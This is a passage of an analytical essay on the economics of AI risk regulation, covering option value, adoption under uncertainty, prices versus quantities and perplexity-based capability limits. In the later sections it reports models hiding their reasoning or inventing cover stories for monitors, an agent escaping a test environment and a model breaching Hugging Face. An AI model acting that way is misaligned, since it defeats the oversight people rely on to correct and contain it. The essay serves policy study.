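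B = 1/(1 − w) − 1 and K = 1/(1 − τ) − 1.

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, but the costs multiply, because society pays for each project out of what the others have left. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of all B) / (product of all (1 + K)).

In one of their examples, people would pay 50 percent of consumption to avert catastrophe X, and averting it would cost 33 percent. They would pay 37.5 percent to avert Y and the same to avert Z, and averting each would cost 20 percent.

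| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Y only | 1.28 |
| X only | 1.33 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.37 |
| X and Y | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |

X is the best choice if society can avert only one catastrophe, but the best overall plan leaves X out. All three projects would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Such an analysis gives the right answer when the projects are small in total or when utility is logarithmic.

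Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven real dangers, using rough guesses for each one's cost, severity and arrival rate (the average number of times it occurs per year). With η = 2, society should prevent five of them but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. AI was not on their list, but a society that spent a tenth of its output on AI safety would have to reconsider its other precautions, because each further sacrifice would hurt more.

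The same rule covers what Martin and Pindyck call bonanzas, projects such as basic research that might suddenly raise consumption. In their model, removing a chance of a large loss can be worth more than creating an equal chance of unlimited consumption. With η = 2 and both growth and the discount rate at 2 percent, a project that created a 1 percent chance each year of unlimited consumption would be worth 20 percent of consumption. Removing a 1 percent chance each year of losing half of all consumption would be worth 25 percent.

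Preventing disasters can therefore be a stronger argument for AI than making people richer. In Martin and Pindyck's figures, people would pay 34 percent of consumption to remove all seven dangers. If an AI removed all seven at no cost, and a year of life were worth six years of consumption, a planner with η = 2 would accept a one-time extinction risk of about 4 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity, likewise finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more.

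Whether AI could remove more extinction risk than it adds depends on how large the other threats are. Growiec and Prettner cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points of that coming from AI. That leaves about 7 points for everything else, so even an AI that eliminated every other threat would remove less risk by 2100 than it added. Over several centuries the balance could reverse, because the other dangers recur every year while the launch of a powerful AI might be dangerous only once. But AI could also make those dangers worse, for example by helping people design deadly pathogens or making a nuclear war more likely to escalate.

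## Should precautions come now or after learning more?

A society that does not know whether a technology is safe can use it, give it up, or wait and learn more. In the 1970s, economists began to calculate the value of waiting for decisions about building on land that nobody could restore afterwards. Climate economists began using the same reasoning in the 1990s, and others have applied it to AI since 2023.

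### The value of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) applied it to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

Suppose such a road would bring benefits worth 10 in its first years. After that, it would be worth either 20 more or, if people come to miss the forest badly, −30, with equal chances. Building now is worth 10 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = 5. A planner who replaces the later benefits with their average of −5 sees no gain from waiting, so she builds. But if she will know which case is true by the end of the first years, she can wait until then, build only in the good case, and expect 0.5 × 20 = 10.

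Option value is the gain that this planner overlooks. If B is the later net benefit of the road,

option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0),

which is 10 − 0 = 10 here. It is never negative and does not depend on risk aversion. Henry proved that planners who work with averages choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, spelled out two conditions. Waiting has value only if the planner learns something by waiting, and the information has value only if she is still free to act on it.

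Building at once can be the better choice even when option value is positive. If the road's first years were worth 20 instead of 10, building at once would be worth 15 and waiting would still be worth 10. The net advantage of waiting would then be −5, compared with 5 in the original example. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a critic who had confused this net advantage with option value.

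### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before the damage is certain. But money spent on cutting emissions, for example by building wind farms, is also hard to recover if warming proves mild. Fisher showed that the formula for the forest is equivalent to the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck derived for a firm deciding whether to build a factory. Delaying spending on clean energy therefore has an option value too, because the spending is sunk.

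Suppose warming will cause damage of either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and that clean energy costs 30 whenever society builds it. Building now prevents all the damage and costs 30. Waiting until the damage is certain saves the 30 in the mild case, but in the severe case a share s of the damage has become unavoidable. The expected cost of waiting is

0.5 × (30 + 100s).

If s is zero, waiting costs 15 and is better. If s is 50 percent, waiting costs 40, and society should build now. The two choices cost the same when s is 30 percent.

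Economists who studied realistic versions of this problem mostly found that the answer could be either to act now or to wait. Charles Kolstad showed in 1996 that the permanence of emissions strengthens the case for early cuts only if society might later want net emissions below zero. Otherwise, society can make up for past emissions by cutting more later. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph found in 1997 that the prospect of learning could justify either higher or lower emissions today. In Pindyck's 2000 model, more uncertainty generally favoured delay, because adopting a policy commits society to its whole cost at once, whereas waiting another year adds only one year of emissions.

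Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found in 2000 that the answer also depends on η. In their model, the prospect of better science justifies cutting back today only if prudence, which measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. In the standard utility function, prudence is (η + 1)/c and absolute risk aversion is η/c, so the condition holds only when η is below 1, and most estimates are higher. People who expect to know more later can respond better, so they feel safer now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists recognised, but it agrees that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in the standard function also means a high η.

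Weitzman's answer rested on the long delays in the climate system. In 2011 he accepted that waiting to see would make sense for a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide, which leaves the air quickly, but greenhouse gases stay there much longer. He had written in 2009 that a doubling of their concentration from pre-industrial levels was essentially unavoidable within about 40 years. Slow warming gives people time to adapt, but it also means that today's temperatures reflect only part of the warming that past emissions will cause, so the evidence arrives late.

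Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, doubted that we would learn much by waiting, because most of the uncertainties had barely shrunk in two decades. They were too pessimistic about climate sensitivity, which scientists narrowed down in 2020. They also noted that getting the most useful data would require experimenting on a copy of the Earth. AI developers can copy a model and test the copy thousands of times, so they should learn more by waiting than climate scientists can, provided the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

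### A worked example for AI

Suppose deploying a new AI system yields +100 with probability 95 percent and −1,000 with probability 5 percent. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. Waiting reduces the gain from a safe system by a fifth, to 80. If the developers learn while waiting whether the system is safe, they deploy it only if it is, and waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 80 = 76. If they learn nothing, they face the same risk for a smaller gain, and the expected value falls to 76 − 50 = 26.

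Real tests usually lie between these extremes. If waiting would expose a dangerous system with probability r and would never flag a safe one, then waiting is worth 26 + 50r, which is better than deploying now if r is above 38 percent.

A larger loss makes it more important that the tests catch dangerous systems. If the bad outcome were −10,000, deploying now would be worth −405, so it would be better to give up the system. Waiting would be better than giving it up only if the tests caught at least 85 percent of dangerous systems.

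The example so far assumes that the developers can learn about the system without using it. If they can learn only by using it, they could release it to a tenth of its users first and to everyone else later if no harm appears. A safe system would then yield 10 from the early users and 72 from the rest. The value of the trial depends on what a dangerous system would do to the early users.

| Choice | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value |
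|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy to everyone now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 80 | 0 | 76 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 80 | −1,000 | 26 |
| Trial, with harm in proportion to use | 82 | −100 | 73 |
| Trial, with full harm at any scale | 82 | −1,000 | 28 |

If harm is proportional to use, as it might be with bad medical advice, a trial is almost as good as knowing in advance whether the system is harmful. If the danger is that the system escapes human control, a trial is worse than deploying to everyone at once, because it delays the benefits without limiting the harm.

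### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Two economic models of AI adoption reach nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn about a new technology over time, whether or not anyone uses it. Each sector of the economy can switch to the new technology, which grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, since a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

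If p is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, and h is the yearly rate at which a disaster would reveal itself, each quiet year lowers p at the rate

h × p × (1 − p).

In their numerical example, p starts at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to cover lesser harms. A disaster would take an average of 20 years to appear, half of the affected sectors could not switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows what share of sectors should have adopted the new technology, according to their formulas.

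| Years without disaster | Probability of disaster | Adoption if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and accelerates as confidence grows. After the early years, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and a few years of delay matter little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman get this result without assuming risk aversion. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

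The exact figures deserve little weight. With a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 3.8 percent, permanent damage counts almost in full however distant it is, and this explains much of the delay. By comparison, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Acemoglu and Lensman attribute such haste partly to firms bearing only some of the harm they might cause.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption and may also cause damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

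If people can reverse adoption, full adoption is best whenever the probability of harm is below

(1 + β)b / (d + βb),

where β is the discount factor. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs imply a plus.) The table applies his model to damage ten times the benefit, with no discounting.

| Probability of harm | Best first-period adoption without learning | With learning by doing, reversible | With learning by doing, irreversible |
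|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 11% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 11 and 15 percent, a planner who could not learn would reject AI, but one who can learn and reverse course should adopt it fully to find out whether it is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, the optimist at 8 percent should be more cautious, while the pessimist at 11 percent should still adopt some AI in order to learn. If a laboratory also had more than a 28 percent chance of detecting the harm, the planner at 8 percent should adopt nothing in the first period.

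Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in the laboratory as in the world, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

Environmental economists had the same dispute forty years earlier. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the case for some development is stronger if development is the only way to get information, and gave the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off California. But they thought most of the uncertainty concerned environmental harm, which scientists can study without building anything. They also asked how much development is needed to learn, since drilling one exploratory well may provide nearly as much information as developing a full oil field.

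This distinction helps show where each economic model of AI applies. Gans wrote mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which he considered similar to the harms of earlier information technology. Use can reveal such harms while they are still limited. He associated catastrophic risk with more general AI than existed then. For loss of control, the first clear sign from use might be the catastrophe itself. But the learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume does not fit that danger well either, because a decade without running a system would provide little evidence of what it would do. Deliberate testing is the obvious alternative to both kinds of learning, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest future work on trying a technology in a few sectors first.

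### Which steps can be reversed?

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can restrict it, replace it or switch it off, though customers may suffer. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy. The company can't recall those copies, even if someone finds a dangerous use for them a year later.

Dependence builds up more gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after they were shown to harm learning. A hosted service can become hard to withdraw once hospitals or power companies have dismissed the people who used to do its work. Gans recommends funding several AI designs so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful.

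An AI takeover would be irreversible by definition, and it might not require a public release. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was still unreleased. Even training a sufficiently capable model or using it inside the company may require caution.

### The pace of safety and the pace of capability

Waiting helps only if knowledge about safety catches up with the systems being built. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. A two-year safety study of today's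 models would therefore describe systems far weaker than the newest ones by the time it appeared.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how long a model can work alone on messy projects, but weaker evidence about danger, because some harmful tasks, such as breaking into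 a computer, have a clear test of success.

AI may also speed up capability research more than safety research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Much safety research depends on the kind of judgement needed to design such tests. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the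 evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Governments and other outsiders therefore learn less than the company does.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

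The sources are anonymous, and the article does not establish what share of employees agree with them. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But the sources report that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them, which is a problem for anyone who plans to wait and test. In the worked example, this lowers r, the chance that testing exposes a dangerous system. If the probability of disaster also rises from 5 to 10 percent, deploying now is worth −10, and waiting is worthwhile only if r is above 28 percent; below that, the best choice is not to deploy at all.

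### Early precaution or more evidence?

The argument for early precaution is strongest where one failure could be final, because omitting a needed precaution could lose everything permanently, while a needless delay loses only part of the gain. Fast progress also leaves less time to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. If he is even roughly right, a government that waits for clear evidence may have only months to pass and enforce a law.

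Supporters of postponing precautions can answer that a pause adds no knowledge unless someone uses it to learn, and that each year of a pause delays cures and higher incomes. Safety research on today's models may not apply to later designs, so pausing early could use up a delay that would be more useful later. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) proposed more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. Rules also have sunk costs. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, warn that a government acting on poor information may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules, though one that acts too late may no longer be able to govern the technology.

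The case for learning through use is convincing for hosted services whose harm grows with the number of users. It fails for publishing the weights of a model that might help people build weapons, and for training a system that might escape control, because even a small trial could do great harm. Those steps should wait for evidence from testing. If the tests are too weak to provide that evidence, waiting achieves little unless the tests improve.

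Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build their capacity to regulate AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. The worked example gives a rough value for that capacity. If tests would catch only 20 percent of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 36 and deploying now is worth 45, so the developers do better to deploy. If better inspectors and tests raised the figure to 60 percent, waiting would be worth 56, which is 11 more than deploying now. Society should therefore be willing to pay up to 11 for the improvement, more than a tenth of what a safe system would yield, before anyone knows whether the system is dangerous.

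## Should dangerous AI be limited by price or by quantity?

A government that wants less of a harmful activity can put a price on it, such as a tax on each tonne of pollution, or cap the total amount. If the government knew exactly what cutting back would cost firms, both methods would give the same result, because it could set the price that produces the cut it wants. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) worked out which method does better when the government has to guess those costs.

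### The 1974 result

Suppose each further unit of pollution that firms cut costs them c more than the one before and brings b less benefit, because the first cuts prevent the most harm. The regulator knows b and c but misjudges the level of firms' costs by a random amount with variance σ².

Under a cap, firms cut by the amount the regulator chose, whatever it costs. Under a charge, they cut until one more unit would cost more than paying the charge, so they cut less than she planned if costs are high and more if costs are low. This flexibility saves σ²/(2c) on average. But it also makes pollution unpredictable, and the extra harm when pollution is high exceeds the harm avoided when it is low. The variation therefore costs bσ²/(2c²) on average, and the net advantage of the charge is

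σ²/(2c) − bσ²/(2c²) = σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

With σ² = 4 and c = 1, flexibility is worth 2. If b = 0.2, the variation in pollution does damage worth 0.4, so the charge is better than the cap by 1.6. If b = 5, the damage is 10, and the charge is worse by 8. Greater uncertainty about costs widens the gap between the two methods, but which one is better depends only on whether b is larger than c.

### Why climate economists mostly favoured a carbon price

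For carbon dioxide, b is small over any short period. The amount in the air grows by only about 0.6 percent a year, so if a charge let emissions run 10 percent too high for a year, the total would be about 0.06 percent higher than planned, and the harm from one more tonne would hardly change. But firms' costs can rise steeply if they have to cut emissions quickly.

Pizer (2002), in *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change*, simulated both methods in a model of the world economy and found that the best charge produced about five times the expected gain of the best cap. He also tested a hybrid, in which the government issues a fixed number of permits but sells more at a set trigger price. A trigger of $50 per tonne of carbon turned an emissions target's expected loss of $3 trillion into a small gain.

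*Regulating stock externalities under uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) adapts Weitzman's formula to pollutants that accumulate. The relative slopes of marginal costs and benefits still matter, but so do the discount rate, how fast the pollutant decays and whether cost surprises persist. If costs stay higher than expected for decades, a fixed charge lets excess emissions build up, which weakens the case for it. Newell and Pizer still found that a charge did several times better than a cap for climate change.

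A sharp threshold reverses this conclusion. If a little more carbon dioxide would set off the collapse of an ice sheet, the tonne that crosses the threshold does far more harm than the tonnes before it. b is then very large, and a charge that lets emissions rise slightly too high could be disastrous.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Uncertainty about the threshold makes a charge more attractive. Suppose a catastrophe costing 1,000 happens if some activity passes a certain level, and the regulator's belief about that level follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If she aims for one standard deviation below her central estimate, the slope b is about 242/s². The table again uses c = 1 and σ² = 4.

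| Uncertainty about the threshold, s | Slope b | Advantage of a charge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.7 | −17.4 |
| 10 | 2.4 | −2.8 |
| 20 | 0.6 | +0.8 |
| 50 | 0.1 | +1.8 |

When s is large, the danger is spread over a wide range, so each extra unit of activity adds roughly the same risk. A charge per unit equal to that risk times the loss then works well.

A larger loss favours the cap again. If the loss is 100,000 and the regulator keeps the same target, the cap is better for any s up to about 156. She would probably aim lower, since her target leaves a 16 percent chance of disaster. If she aims three standard deviations below her central estimate, the curve is flatter there, and the cap is better only for s up to about 36. So for a catastrophe as bad as extinction, a cap can be the better choice even if the regulator has only a vague idea of where the threshold is.

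### Which case does AI resemble?

Some harms from AI, such as bad medical advice and fraud, grow in proportion to use. Each additional user adds about as much expected harm as the last, so b is small and a charge is suitable.

Loss of control looks more like the threshold case, and the argument from slow accumulation does not apply to it. Knowledge of how to build AI accumulates, as carbon dioxide does, but much faster. METR's time horizon grows about tenfold a year, so about nine-tenths of its level at the end of a year is new, compared with well under 1 percent for carbon dioxide. If a charge were too low, AI could go far past a dangerous threshold before a regulator had time to raise the charge.

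Another reason to prefer a cap is that a breakthrough can make restraint more expensive for a company and the technology more dangerous at the same time. The 1974 formula assumes that surprises about cost and surprises about harm are unrelated. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 how much a correlation between them can matter. A positive correlation reduces the advantage of a charge by the covariance of the two surprises, divided by c. In the example with b = 0.2, suppose that surprises about harm also have a standard deviation of 2 and that their correlation with cost surprises is 0.5. The covariance is then 2, and the charge goes from 1.6 better than the cap to 0.4 worse, because companies would pay it and continue development in the cases where the danger was greatest.

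### The instruments available for AI

The table classifies the main proposals by what they fix and what they leave to the companies.

| Instrument | Type | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on computing power or AI use | Price | How much companies build and use |
| Liability for harm | Price, paid afterwards | How much care companies take |
| Licence | Quantity: which systems may operate | What refusals cost |
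| Pause | Quantity: no new training for a time | What the delay costs |
| Capability limit | Quantity: the most capable system allowed | What companies give up by stopping there |
| Cap with extra permits at a set price | Hybrid | Both, within limits |

Compute thresholds, defined by the number of operations used to train a model, are usually neither prices nor quantity limits. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's law SB 53 covers models above 10^26. These thresholds determine which developers must follow certain rules, but they don't limit how large a model may be. A threshold becomes a quantity limit only if the law forbids training above it or requires a licence that regulators sometimes refuse.

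Liability works as a price only if the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, which *The Black Hole Case* would value at $30 quadrillion. The expected harm is $30 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. Nobody would be left to sue it after an extinction. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller incidents that could have been far worse. This would help if catastrophes usually follow near misses, but not if the first serious failure causes extinction.

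A tax collected in advance avoids that problem, but the government has to choose the rate. At the same valuation, the tax on a training run that adds a 1 in a million risk of extinction should be $30 billion. For a run that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk, it should be $3 trillion, which is more than any company could afford, so the tax would be a ban. Informed forecasters' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 150, so the taxes based on them would differ by the same factor.

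The economic models of AI regulation closest to this question compare similar instruments without using Weitzman's formula. Acemoglu and Lensman found that a single tax on all sectors helps but is generally not enough, because the risks differ between sectors. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that mandatory testing or approval alone does not produce the best outcome. Combining testing with liability comes close if the tests are cheap and reveal the harm, even when developers can pay only part of the damage.

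Pizer's hybrid suits carbon better than AI. It lets firms exceed the cap by paying a trigger price when compliance is unexpectedly expensive. An AI developer with that option would pay to exceed a safety limit when it expected the largest profits from its next model. A more suitable combination would charge for ordinary harms and put a firm limit on the few steps that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

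### OpenAI's proposal for a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed such a limit. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

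Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised Altman and Brockman's two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They said that OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped a test environment, and that this had hurt it competitively. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

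Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of building it. If the model gives the piece that actually comes next a probability p, its loss is −ln p. Developers average this loss over a large body of text, and perplexity is exp(average loss). A model that always gave the right piece a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a 25 percent chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower values mean better predictions, so a limit on capability would be a minimum loss.

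Pachocki argued that most surprising new abilities come from better prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expected further transformative abilities when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He did not know what these abilities would be, and thought developers might not be testing for them. He also expected current ways of checking models to become less reliable. He therefore argued that developers should agree to stop at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

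This is a quantity limit, but nobody knows where the threshold is. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.7 is narrow, which would favour a cap if it were reliable, but it is an extrapolation from recent progress. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* gives a reason for caution, since researchers can predict how pretraining performance improves as models grow but have had much less success predicting what the models will be able to do.

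### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks. A limit on loss would therefore give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

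His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table gives the figures that Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
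| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI in that time. It would matter more now, because pretraining has improved rapidly since GPT-5.3.

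Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the scores of the best such models (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for METR's time horizon, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 7, and a year's growth would fall from tenfold to a little over threefold. That slowdown would be considerable, but it is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

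Some objections to perplexity are easier to fix. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more pieces per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per piece. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 130 pieces and the other into 180, their losses per piece are 0.92 and 0.67, so a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are not hard.

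Gaming is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a capable model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so it complies with any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but a company could use subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick.

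Larsen and colleagues worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods that went unused while the limit was in force. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, arguing that the time gained can outweigh the faster progress later. They would prefer to restrict the discovery of new training methods too.

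The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". By Faisal's account, Kaplan wants three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies.

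### AI has no tonne

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate whoever emits it, and regulators can calculate emissions from fuel sales. Governments can therefore tax or cap carbon using the same unit. AI has no agreed unit of danger, or even of capability.

A cap works with a cruder unit than a charge does. To enforce a cap, a regulator only needs a measure that ranks systems correctly, so that she can tell which are above the limit. To set a uniform charge, she needs every unit to add about the same harm. Suppose she charges $1 billion for each extra hour of METR's time horizon. Going from 1 to 2 hours costs a company $1 billion, and going from 16 to 32 costs $16 billion. If she charges for each doubling instead, both steps cost the same, and companies will make different choices. A cap of 32 hours is the same policy on either scale. The slopes b and c also change with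 the scale, so she has to choose a unit before applying the 1974 formula to AI capability.

The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. The first version of the Epoch Capabilities Index scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and a later version scored it at 150, because Epoch had changed the scale. If hours of time horizon were equal units, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. The essay accepts that capability measures usually rank models roughly correctly, which may be enough for a cap. Pretraining loss does not, since it ranks GPT-4.5 above o3.

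Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to a tonne of emissions, because an inspector can count chips and hours. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments largely based their rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes this assumption as reasonable when the EU drafted its law, because pretraining then used 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Other methods now account for much more of the gain in capability. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If that amount halves every eight months, then after two years a threshold of 10^26 operations allows models that would once have needed 8 × 10^26.

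Anthropic has already trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that a threshold of 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, and Anthropic now recommends 10^25. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer backslashN feared that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to build dangerous systems. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26, since McCandlish had spoken only of most models. Even so, any compute threshold will have to keep falling, and a lower one covers more developers, most of whom pose little danger.

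How dangerous an AI system is depends on its capability, what it tends to do, who can use it and how well people can monitor it, so even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to measure danger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore tracks how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power, but no formula combines these into one number to tax or cap.

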